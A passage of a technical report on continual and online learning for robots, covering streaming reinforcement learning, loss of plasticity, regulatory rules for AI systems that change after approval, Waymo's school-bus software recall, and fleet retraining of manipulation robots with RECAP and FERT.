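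Domberg and Schildbach acknowledge that a reinforcement learning system has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it. Their car trained in a laboratory, where a crash would do little damage. The robot that learned to turn also practised in a laboratory, for 11 hours, and an automatic reset moved it to a new position every two minutes. After six hours it still missed the target direction by a consistent margin. A robot in a warehouse or on a public road has no such resets, and its mistakes can do more harm.

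How far a robot should adapt depends on whether help is available. Domberg and Schildbach suggest that an inspection robot with a faulty joint may only need to learn to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic. A stuck planetary rover may have to keep trying, even if this strains its parts.

A separate safety controller could block dangerous actions while the robot learns. Domberg and Schildbach mention controllers that predict the result of each action using a model of the machine. But an unexpected change may make that model wrong too. Simple limits on speed or force depend less on an accurate model, though they restrict what the robot can try.

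### Forgetting old skills and losing the ability to learn

A network uses the same parameters in many situations, so an update that helps in one can hurt in another. Mixing old records into training can protect against catastrophic forgetting, but streaming has none to mix in, and Domberg and Schildbach deliberately exclude theirs. They argue that a car trained partly on data from before the socks were added might keep taking corners too fast.

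The harm from forgetting depends on how conditions change. A car that has adapted to good grip and forgotten how to handle slippery tyres will spin when they return, while one that has adapted to slippery tyres will drive too slowly for a while after it regains grip.

Few experiments measure forgetting, and Vitchutripop and colleagues did not study it. When the floor's friction alternated, Stream-AC did better on later visits to the same friction level. But the robot had 2 million steps on each visit, so Elsayed and colleagues cannot tell whether it remembered the floor or learned it again. To find out, they would have to measure its performance right after each switch.

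A robot can also keep a separate policy for each situation. Domberg and Schildbach describe earlier systems that pair each policy with a model and create a new pair when none of the existing models predicts well. This protects old skills, but the robot must train from scratch for every new situation.

Loss of plasticity, the gradual decline of a network's ability to learn, is a separate problem. It can happen in networks like those in the quadruped study, where each unit's output h lies between −1 and 1 and only a fraction 1 − h² of any correction passes through the unit. This fraction is 75% at h = 0.5 but about 2% at h = 0.99. If many units are stuck near −1 or 1, the network hardly learns from new experience.

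Layer normalisation keeps the inputs to the units in a moderate range. Continual backpropagation gives each unit a score u and occasionally resets units with low scores. Vitchutripop and colleagues calculate the score as

u ← ηu + (1 − η)(1 − h²) Σ|w|,

where Σ|w| is the total strength of the unit's outgoing connections and η, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the score changes. A unit scores low if it is stuck or has little influence on the next layer.

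After the goals shifted, the version with continual backpropagation was the first to recover noticeably. It had also lost the most performance during the warm-start, when the environment had not changed. A setting that helps a network learn quickly can also make it lose more of what it has already learned, and an operator has to choose the setting before knowing whether the environment will change.

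### The case for agents that never stop learning

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that many deployed agents should keep learning permanently. In the usual practice, which they call "train-then-fix", developers train a policy, freeze it, and retrain it only when its performance has fallen too far.

Their argument concerns what they call measurable deployment. An agent is in this situation if it lacks the capacity, time or data to find an optimal policy but still receives a reliable reward after deployment. They give four reasons why its world will not stand still:

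- The agent's own actions change its surroundings.
- Outside causes such as wear, seasons or markets change them too.
- People change the agent's goals.
- The agent meets situations that its training did not include.

No policy available to the agent is then best in every situation it will meet. Behdin and colleagues conclude that the best agent never stops using its reward to improve. They exempt problems with a known solution, such as checkers, which a computer program already plays perfectly. They also accept that an agent with no reward has nothing to learn from.

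The conclusion applies to the best possible learner. A real learner can do worse than a frozen policy, as happened during the warm-start in the quadruped study. Behdin and colleagues also accept that periodic retraining is a form of continual learning. They object that people usually decide when to retrain and what to change, although the agent could often judge this better from its own experience.

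They illustrate the argument with the Rusting Pendulum, a simulated rod with a motor at its hinge. The agent has to swing the rod upright and keep it there while the hinge gets stiffer. The rod's angular velocity θ̇ changes according to

θ̇ₜ₊₁ = θ̇ₜ + [ (3g/2l)yₜ + (3/ml²)Aₜ − bₜθ̇ₜ ]Δt.

The first term in the brackets is the effect of gravity, where g is gravitational acceleration, l and m are the rod's length and mass, and yₜ is one of its position coordinates. The second is the effect of the agent's torque Aₜ. The third is the friction from rust, whose coefficient bₜ grows roughly with the square of time, plus some random noise. The reward at each step is −(θ² + 0.1θ̇² + 0.001A²), which is highest when the rod is upright and still and the motor applies little torque.

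One agent learns throughout a single episode of 250,000 steps, choosing among seven torques, with a step size of 0.1 and a λ of 0.95. For comparison, the experimenters save its policy every 30,000 steps and run these checkpoints without further learning. With an ordinary pendulum, the later checkpoints do as well as the learner. With a rusting pendulum, the checkpoints lack the torque to overcome the extra friction and their performance falls, while the learner's stays close to the best possible. The pattern holds across 30 runs, but Behdin and colleagues report it only as curves, without average scores.

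A fixed schedule becomes increasingly inadequate because the rust grows quadratically. If bₜ = ct², friction rises between checkpoints n and n + 1 in proportion to (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1, so it rises 15 times as much in the eighth interval as in the first. An operator who retrained whenever performance fell below a limit would have to do so more and more often.

The experiment favours the learner. Rust builds up gradually, so the latest policy is always a good starting point, whereas a novelty is sudden. The agent receives an exact reward at every step, and a falling rod does no damage. Its value function is a simple linear formula rather than a deep network, so the instability that Elsayed and colleagues had to overcome hardly arises. The experiment also doesn't include a policy that, like RMA, estimates the current friction from recent movement, which might cope with the rust without any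 change to its parameters.

### When the tested agent is no longer the one in use

If an agent's policy changes after testing, its developers have not tested the policy it is now running. A robot that updates its network 20 times a second produces 72,000 versions an hour, and nobody can validate each one.

In response to this objection, Behdin and colleagues argue that a fixed policy is not a safe alternative, because as the world changes, the policy either becomes unsafe or needs people to intervene, which has its own risks. They recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy that can take over if the learner behaves unexpectedly.

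Old test results lose their value when conditions change. A braking test on dry ground is weak evidence about braking on ice, even if the software is identical. Robots that keep training and robots with a fixed policy therefore both need new tests when conditions change, but this does not make the ones that keep training safer.

A fixed policy is easier to retest than one that keeps learning, because engineers can copy it, add the suspected change to a simulator and observe how it behaves. A learner's behaviour also depends on what has happened to it since deployment, so two robots that leave the factory with identical software can develop different faults. On the slippery floor, the five runs with ObGD started from the same parameters, but their peak success rates averaged 42% with a standard deviation of 19 points.

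If the fallback policy is the old checkpoint, it protects against a learner that goes wrong in familiar conditions, but in new conditions it may be the same policy that failed. A safe stop is a better fallback if the robot can stop safely.

Developers could instead test the learning procedure by putting many copies of the learner through many different changes and examining the worst results as well as the average. This would reveal procedures that often fail. Like domain randomization, though, it covers only the changes that somebody thought to include.

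### American and European rules on systems that change

Regulators have had to decide which updates need a new review. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how manufacturers can get advance approval for certain future changes to an AI-enabled device. The current version, from August 2025, follows one from December 2024.

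The plan's three parts describe the planned changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and install them, and assess their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it agrees, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each.

According to the National Law Review, the 2024 version of the FDA's guidance applied both to changes made by people and to those made automatically by software (continuous learning). A device that learns in service is therefore not excluded in principle. However, that version refers to "specific, planned device modifications". *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the 2025 text also sets out when a modification still requires a new submission. The guidance is not legally binding, and manufacturers may propose another approach that meets the law.

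The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems in general. Providers must have these systems assessed for conformity with the Act, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. *Article 43.4*, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, says that a change to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and included it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

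This wording is from the Act as adopted in 2024, and the main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The EU has also moved to narrow the definition of a "safety component", which is one of the grounds for classifying a system as high-risk. According to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the old definition risked classifying too many systems this way. The rule may therefore not apply to some robots.

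Both sets of rules concern changes to the product. Recital 128 gives the examples of a new operating system, software architecture or intended purpose. If a frozen policy becomes dangerous because the world has changed, the policy has not been modified, so its provider has no reason under the rule on modifications to seek a new assessment. Separate duties to monitor products after sale have to cover that danger, the one Behdin and colleagues emphasise.

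### Planning for a change that nobody foresees

By definition, a manufacturer cannot list a novelty in its plan, but it can describe how the system will respond to changes in general. How convincing that description is depends on how much the system can alter.

Neural-Fly adjusts only 12 coefficients. Its developers could set a permitted range for each one in advance and test the drone throughout that range, without having to specify what might cause the coefficients to change, such as wind or a damaged propeller. Domberg and Schildbach's method can alter all 12 million parameters of its model, and no test programme could cover every combination.

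A plan for that kind of method could specify when training may start, which limits on speed and force always apply, which test a new policy must pass, and when the robot must stop. This probably would not satisfy the regulators. The FDA expects specific modifications and an assessment of their risks. The European exception requires the provider to determine changes in the system's performance in advance, but nobody can predict how well a robot will walk after an unknown injury. A provider could at most promise a minimum standard and a safe stop whenever the robot fails to meet it.

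The test is also difficult to run. Engineers have to test a policy for a damaged leg on a robot with that damage, and the only one may be the robot that is still learning. If they first reproduce the damage on another machine or in a simulator, the robot has to wait for them, and the procedure becomes offline validation. If a change falls outside the plan, the manufacturer has to follow the five steps of offline retraining, possibly with a regulator's review before the last step.

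## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

Driverless taxis run by Waymo, which Alphabet owns, were passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025 and filed a report on the defect with the American regulator three weeks later. The school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. Waymo refused, and its cars continued to pass stopped buses after the update.

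Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. The signals are flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus.

### A fault that came with an update

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an inquiry into Waymo's robotaxis on 17 October 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident in Atlanta that prompted it. On 22 September, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board came out of a side street beside a stopped bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down the other side, close to students getting off. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

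Waymo's engineers traced the behaviour to their own software. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had long-standing features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. A software release of 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet was running by mid-September, changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on.

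An update made an older feature dangerous, and Waymo evidently did not catch the problem in its tests before the release. This was a gap between preparation and deployment rather than a novelty in Balloch's sense, because the buses and the law had not changed.

That defect may not explain every illegal pass. Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September and links 12 citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November. But Austin's schools alone had recorded 19 passes by 20 November. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025, three months before the faulty release. Not every pass leads to a citation, so these figures can't show how many passes had another cause.

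### The first fix and the request for a pause

In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that cars were passing stopped school buses more often, found the cause and changed the software. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to release the change as a hotfix, outside the normal schedule. Waymo validated it and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The last car received it 56 days after the first known case.

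Waymo told the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) about the updates in a letter of 5 November. Austin ISD's lawyers replied on 20 November with *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). They listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

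The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, a little over eight hours a day, until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district's police chief told WSMV that Waymo "respectfully declined to stop operating" (*Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025).

The five later violations are weak evidence that the fix had failed, though the district took them as proof. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, the latest happened on 14 November, three days before the installation was complete. Some or all of the cars involved may still have been running the old software.

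### A recall that left the cars in service

In a US software recall, the manufacturer formally reports a safety defect and provides a remedy, which it can often send over a data link so the car doesn't have to be brought in. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed its report on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo owns them all, so it had no customers to notify.

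Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) claims that the recall removed 3,067 robotaxis from the road. Waymo's report does not describe any such removal. According to Axios's *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company said when it announced the recall that it would not suspend service.

NHTSA treated stopping the cars and updating them as separate decisions. In an e-mail of 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating during the hours in question, whether it had developed a suitable fix, and whether it would file a recall for that fix. Stopping the cars lowers the risk at once, even if nobody knows the cause yet, while an update lowers it only if the engineers have found and corrected the cause.

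Waymo has not said whether the fix involved retraining a neural network. It reported only that the new software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Engineers could have made that change by rewriting a rule or retraining a model. The case is therefore better evidence about withdrawal and validation than about learning from stored data.

### Violations after the update

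On 19 December, more than a month after the last car received the fix, a bus camera in Austin filmed a Waymo car that slowed but did not fully stop while an adult and a child crossed the street. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* reports that the district had counted 22 incidents by then, with children visible in seven of the videos. The total was 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

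The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, began its own investigation on 23 January 2026. Its preliminary account of one incident, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), points to a different kind of failure from the one in Waymo's recall report:

1. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car met a school bus coming the other way, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.
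2. The car asked a remote assistant, a person who advises cars from a distance, whether this was a school bus with active signals.
3. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No".
4. The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop. Nobody was hurt.

The November fix was meant to keep a car stopped for a bus with active signals. In this incident, the car could not determine whether the signals were active, and a human assistant gave it the wrong answer. A better driving policy might have made the assistant's help unnecessary, but Waymo could also have reduced the risk by training its assistants better or by keeping the car stationary until a second person agreed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of this incident or of the others in Austin.

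On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had solved the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy. NHTSA will examine the remedy and the causes of those later incidents. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* adds that the agency had just closed its original inquiry, and that Waymo favours further talks on how recalls should work for driving software that changes over time.

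Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. It did not specify what it had changed. The absence of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

### Collecting data from parked buses

In early December 2025, the Austin district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for tests. Waymo brought two cars to the four-hour session, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed the session.

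Waymo later told The Independent that it had worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions" and was reviewing the results. This probably refers to the same session, which would mean Waymo was still gathering relevant data at least two weeks after it finished installing its first fix.

That doesn't prove the fix failed for lack of data. The defect in the recall report concerned a car's decision to start moving, and pictures of bus lights might not have exposed it. But they could have helped with the question the car sent to the remote assistant in January.

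The session is also relevant to Balloch's worry about poor performance during data collection, because a parked bus with its lights on provides examples without endangering a child. Waymo could have arranged such a session before it carried its first passenger in Austin. Some data are harder to stage, since a parking lot does not reproduce a busy road where other drivers ignore the bus and children cross from both sides.

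### Partial withdrawal by time and place

Waymo's later recalls show that it could restrict its service quickly. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected potentially impassable floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was likely. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

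Roadworks led to a longer restriction. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 18 May, seven more cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it had found and addressed the root causes.

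| Hazard | Restriction on service | Software update |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | Waymo declined the pause that Austin's schools requested | 5–17 November 2025 |
| Flooded fast roads | Limits by time and place from 20 April 2026 | Still in development on 6 May 2026 |
| Freeway construction zones | Freeway driving restricted from 19 May 2026; service began to resume on 25 June | 16–29 June 2026 |

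The freeway restriction lasted 37 days, during which the cars could still work on other roads. Balloch's objection about withdrawal therefore does not apply to this fleet, because Waymo could withdraw its cars during particular hours or from particular places and types of road.

Pausing the robotaxis while school buses were running would probably have disrupted Waymo's service more than the flood restrictions did. The pause would have covered both rush hours on every school day until the repair was finished. Restricting the cars by place would also have been difficult, because school buses stop on ordinary streets all over a city.

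### The arguments for continuing and for pausing

Waymo's case for staying on the road rests on its overall safety record. In December 2025 it claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* notes that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. If passengers switched to ordinary taxis during a pause, some of them would be at greater risk, and so would the pedestrians around them.

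Waymo also argued that it was better than people at this task. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) quotes Waymo's statement that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week and that none of the incidents had caused a collision. Human drivers do often break this law in Austin, where bus cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year.

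These totals cannot show whether Waymo or human drivers do better around school buses, because people drive far more cars. A fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus for both. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each of its vehicles had encountered. Waymo's statement about "thousands" of encounters is too vague for calculating this rate.

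The 24 illegal passes in Austin caused no collisions, but they are too few to show that the risk was low. If every pass independently carries the same probability p of hitting someone, the probability of no collision in 24 passes is (1 − p)²⁴. That is about 48% for p = 3%, and still about 5% for p = 12%. Austin could therefore have had no collisions even if the risk were far too high to accept. The true risk may be much lower, since Waymo's cars kept scanning for pedestrians as they passed.

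The district's argument was about a specific danger at known times. A driver with an excellent record still has to stop for a school bus, and Waymo's average safety over all its driving is little evidence of how safely its cars drive when children are crossing. The district also had reason to doubt Waymo's assurances, because violations continued after each one. Most of the cost of a pause would have fallen on Waymo as lost fares, while continued service put students at risk.

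The case for a pause was strongest in October and early November 2025, when Waymo knew of the defect and many of its cars still had it. After 17 November, Waymo could reasonably expect an improvement, but the violation of 19 December was a reason to reconsider. As with any degraded operation, whether to pause depends on how likely a rare accident is, and Waymo, which would lose money from a pause, made that estimate itself.

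### Why individual learning on the road would have been worse

Online adaptation would have been a slow and dangerous way to fix this fault, although it would have let each car correct itself without waiting for a hotfix.

A single car makes the mistake too rarely to learn from it. Suppose, for illustration, that Waymo had 100 cars in Austin. At 1.5 violations a week across the fleet, each car would average one violation every 67 weeks. Waymo's engineers could find the pattern within weeks because they had records from the whole fleet.

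The car would also need feedback that it had done wrong. Most simple reward functions would count passing a bus without hitting anyone as a success, since the car makes progress. A citation arrives long after the manoeuvre, too late for a streaming method to link the two. Programmers could add a penalty for passing a bus with active signals, but the car would have to recognise those signals to apply it.

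Human advice would not reliably solve this. If the car in the January incident had learned from its remote assistant's answer, it would have stored a picture of a school bus with flashing lights under the label "No". It might then have passed the next bus without asking.

Individual learning would also have complicated the investigation. NHTSA asked Waymo which software version was running in each incident, in enough detail to identify specific updates. If more than 3,000 cars had each been changing their own policies, Waymo could not have validated one remedy and installed it in all of them.

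A car that is uncertain can still respond on the spot without changing its policy, for example by staying stopped until the bus has folded in its stop arm. This takes some time and may hold up traffic, but the car can learn to do it without a child being in the road.

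## Manipulation robots retrained between rounds of work

A robot arm on a fixed stand can stop between tasks without endangering anyone. If it fails at folding a shirt or packing a box, it usually wastes a few minutes or some material. Offline retraining therefore suits it much better than it suits a drone or a walking robot.

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI models for robots, trained two-armed robots to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. The robots' policy is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images, joint positions and a written instruction into movements. The training method, RECAP, alternates periods of work with offline training.

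### How a round works

Before the first round, the model trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, and then on demonstrations of the task in question. Each round has three steps:

1. **Collect.** The robots attempt the task under the current policy. During some attempts, a person watches and takes over by remote control when the robot makes a mistake. People also mark each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene.
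2. **Score.** A second network, the value function, trains on all the records of the task so far and learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. **Retrain.** The policy trains on the same records, with a label on each action that shows whether it went better than expected.

Both networks start each round from the original pre-trained checkpoint, not from the previous round's version. Amin and colleagues found that this helps prevent drift over several rounds.

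Human corrections mainly fix large mistakes. They do little to make the robot faster, because its work is disrupted when a person takes over and even experts correct it inconsistently. The robots' own attempts supply the data for finer improvements.

### Learning from good and bad attempts

A policy that simply imitated its own attempts would learn to repeat its mistakes. A failure may also result from something the robot did much earlier. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), a post on the company's website, gives the example of a portafilter (the handled basket for ground coffee) that won't fit into the espresso machine because the robot grasped it at the wrong angle.

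RECAP finds such mistakes through the value function V. The robot receives a reward of −1 at every step, 0 at a successful end and a large penalty at a failed one, so V is roughly minus the number of steps left. The advantage of an action measures how much better things went than V predicted over the next 50 steps, or one second:

A = rₜ + … + rₜ₊₄₉ + V(oₜ₊₅₀) − V(oₜ),

where oₜ is what the robot observes at time t. Suppose V predicts that 400 steps remain. If it predicts 320 a second later, then A = −50 − 320 + 400 = 30, because the robot made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the robot fumbles its grip and the prediction rises to 460, then A = −50 − 460 + 400 = −110.

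An action gets the label "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold, and "negative" otherwise. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robots' new data counts as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was reliable but slow, they lowered this to 10%. Human corrections always count as positive. The policy trains on all the actions and receives the label as an extra input. While the robot is working, the software always supplies the positive label.

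Bayes' rule explains why this improves the policy:

π(a | positive, o) = π(a | o) × P(positive | a, o) / P(positive | o).

Suppose, in an invented example, that the robot grasped the portafilter straight in 20% of its recorded attempts and tilted in 80%. If 80% of the straight grasps but only 20% of the tilted ones were labeled positive, each kind makes up half of the positive examples, so the policy grasps straight 50% of the time when given the positive label, instead of 20%. The software can strengthen this effect without further training. If it squares the ratio π(a | positive, o) / π(a | o) before multiplying by π(a | o) and rescaling, the share of straight grasps rises to 80%. Amin and colleagues use this adjustment sparingly because too much can make the robot's movements aggressive.

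The formula only shifts probability between recorded actions. A network may generalise a little beyond them, but if nobody tried a straight grasp, the labels could not favour it. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that RECAP depends on chance variation in the policy and on human corrections to find new solutions. DreamerV2 had a similar problem in the grid world, where it never stepped into the harmless lava.

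### Measured results

Amin and colleagues measured success rates and throughput (the number of successful completions per hour). The table compares the final policy with the same model after training on demonstrations but before any practice, so the gains come from the data the robots collected.

| Task | Time limit | Attempts collected | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 per round on four robots, without corrections | 2 | Throughput up 50%; success above 90% |
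| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450 autonomous, 287 with corrections | Not stated | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Double espresso | 200 s | 414 autonomous, 429 with corrections | 1 | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved; success above 90% |
| Box assembly in a factory | 600 s | Per round, 600 autonomous and 360 with corrections on three robots | 2 | Throughput doubled; about 90% success at folding and labelling |

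The researchers also trained policies on the T-shirt data with PPO and with advantage-weighted regression, which gives poor actions less weight instead of labelling them. Both methods led to far lower throughput than RECAP.

A round of retraining can also reduce performance. Throughput on the boxes fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. An operator who had stopped after one round would have needed to restore the old checkpoint.

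In another experiment, the robots had to learn not to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds, they succeeded 97% of the time. The main text attributes this to reinforcement learning without any corrections, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment. The results for T-shirts and shorts in the table are better evidence that robots can improve without corrections.

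### The company's demonstrations

Physical Intelligence also filmed its robots working for long periods. According to its post, they made espresso drinks from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home, and assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. These sessions show that the robots can work for hours, but neither the post nor the paper gives a success rate for them. The espresso session lasted 13 hours according to the paper, but 18 by the times in the post.

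The post claims that practice more than doubled the success rate for espresso. This does not fit the paper, which reports a final rate above 90% and says that failures fell by about half. Those figures imply a starting rate of at least about 80%.

### Tests by other groups

Amin and colleagues published the work at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026, but other groups have had to test RECAP with their own versions. *RePO-VLA* (2026) reports that the official code and checkpoints were unavailable, so the team adapted an open-source reproduction. They collected different kinds of data for RECAP and for their own method, and warn that their results do not show which is better.

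*SimPT* (2026) points out that RECAP's value function scores the same attempts it was trained on, so it may partly memorise how they ended instead of evaluating the actions. A version with more carefully calculated advantages plugged in a network cable in 24 of 25 attempts, compared with 18 for standard RECAP. In simulation, with 1,400 trials per version, the success rates were much closer, at 79.4% and 76.5%.

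The largest comparison is in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), by Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues at Tsinghua University, the robot maker AgiBot and the company Infinigence AI. They compared one round of RECAP with their own method, FERT, starting both from the same policy. Each figure is a success rate over 120 trials.

| Task | Starting policy | RECAP | FERT (robots used for training) |
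|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3% | 95.0% | 99.2% (16) |
| Folding clothes | 85.8% | 91.7% | 98.3% (16) |
| Plugging in a charger and moving a phone | 60.0% | 82.5% | 97.5% (16) |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7% | 85.0% | 93.3% (32) |
| Packaging a phone | 79.2% | 75.0% | 98.3% (96) |

RECAP clearly improved the charging task. On the other four tasks, its results differ from the starting policy's by at most seven successes in 120, which could be chance. The setup of the comparison also favours FERT. On phone packaging, RECAP had 458 new attempts and 978 older ones, while the 96 robots using FERT made 9,834 attempts in a day. RECAP also ran for only one round, on an older model that had not been trained with advantage labels. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the original system works.

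### Pooling experience across a fleet

FERT doesn't use corrections, although people still mark successes and failures and reset the scene. When an attempt fails, the program takes up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end. It then searches all the robots' successful attempts for the ten most similar passages, which the policy trains on more often. In a test with 16 robots packaging phones, this search raised the success rate from 64.2% to 86.7%.

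Small fleets did not collect enough useful experience. The success rate on phone packaging fell from 79.2% to 50.8% after training with four robots, and to 70.8% after training with eight. Every robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets had more data, and the experiment cannot show whether 16 robots could match 96 by working six times as long.

Yu and colleagues tested every policy on two robots that had contributed no data, so a robot can benefit from failures it never experienced. This helps when a change affects the whole fleet, such as a new type of phone box. But if one robot bends its gripper, the records of 95 undamaged robots do not show how to work with a bent gripper. The engineers who repaired Curiosity's drill had the same difficulty because their test motors were healthy.

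### Why these robots can pause

The arms in both studies work at tables and do not need to balance, though stopping one halfway through pouring coffee could still cause a spill. The work also has natural breaks. In the 96-robot run, all the robots paused for an hour while their operators had lunch.

If a new policy is better than the old one, the robot soon makes up the work it lost while paused for installation. When the pause lasts p hours and the new policy raises throughput by a fraction g, this takes p/g hours of work. For example, a robot paused for half an hour makes up the lost work in one hour if its throughput rises by 50%.

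Yu and colleagues trained their policy in a data centre while the robots kept working and received new versions of it. Amin and colleagues say they chose separate rounds for convenience, and nothing in RECAP prevents robots from running the old policy while the next one trains.

For a large fleet, strict rounds would waste time. Yu and colleagues replayed the day's records as if each update could happen only after every robot had finished one attempt. The fleet would have completed only 33% as many attempts, because the fast robots would have waited for the slow ones.

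Updating robots in separate rounds, rather than after every action, gives engineers time to test each policy before they install it, an advantage that *Physical AI* also notes. In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) consider changing a robot faster than anyone can verify the changes a drawback in itself. More frequent updates can also reduce performance. With 16 robots, FERT had its highest success rate, 86.7%, when the robots received a new policy every 500 training steps, compared with 75.0% for updates every 100 steps and 80.0% for every 1,500.

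### Work between the change and the next round

Balloch's objection about withdrawal is weak for these robots, but his objection about data still applies. RECAP has data from new conditions only because robots worked in those conditions under a policy that often failed.

The collection period can be long. In the box factory, each round took 960 attempts on three robots, or 320 per robot. At the ten-minute limit, that is up to 53 hours per robot before training, not counting resets. For T-shirts and shorts, 75 attempts per robot at the 200-second limit take about four hours. The old policy controls the robots throughout this time, except when a person takes over.

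Neither study introduced a sudden change after deployment. Both improved policies at tasks that stayed much the same, so they do not show how fast the robots would recover from a novelty. Two features of the methods could slow that recovery:

- **Too few successes.** FERT copies only successful attempts. If a new kind of box causes 99% of attempts to fail, 300 attempts yield three successes on average, and 5% of the time they yield none. RECAP would then need a person to show the robot what to do.
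- **Outdated records.** RECAP keeps all earlier data for the task. If the new cardboard looks different, the network can learn a separate way to fold it. If it looks the same but is stiffer, the old records still present the old movements as good. Domberg and Schildbach excluded earlier data from their model car's training for this reason.

The people who correct the robot limit the damage and supply training data, but RECAP assumes that their corrections are always right. If one of them made a mistake, as the remote assistant did in answering the Waymo car, the robot would be trained to imitate it.

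Whether the interval is acceptable depends on how serious a failure would be. If 20% of the 960 attempts in a round failed, the factory would have 192 badly assembled boxes to redo, which it could probably tolerate. The same number of wrongly packed medicine orders would be much worse, even if the robots learned to pack them perfectly by the next round. The interval is also unacceptable where one mistake can injure somebody before a person can take over, as when a robot lifts a patient.

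In such work, the robot should stop at the first sign of a change and leave the task to people. Engineers could then collect the data on a test bench, with dummies or empty packages, much as Waymo did with parked buses. But to reproduce the change, they would first have to know what it was.

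## A coding assistant and a ride dispatcher updated in service

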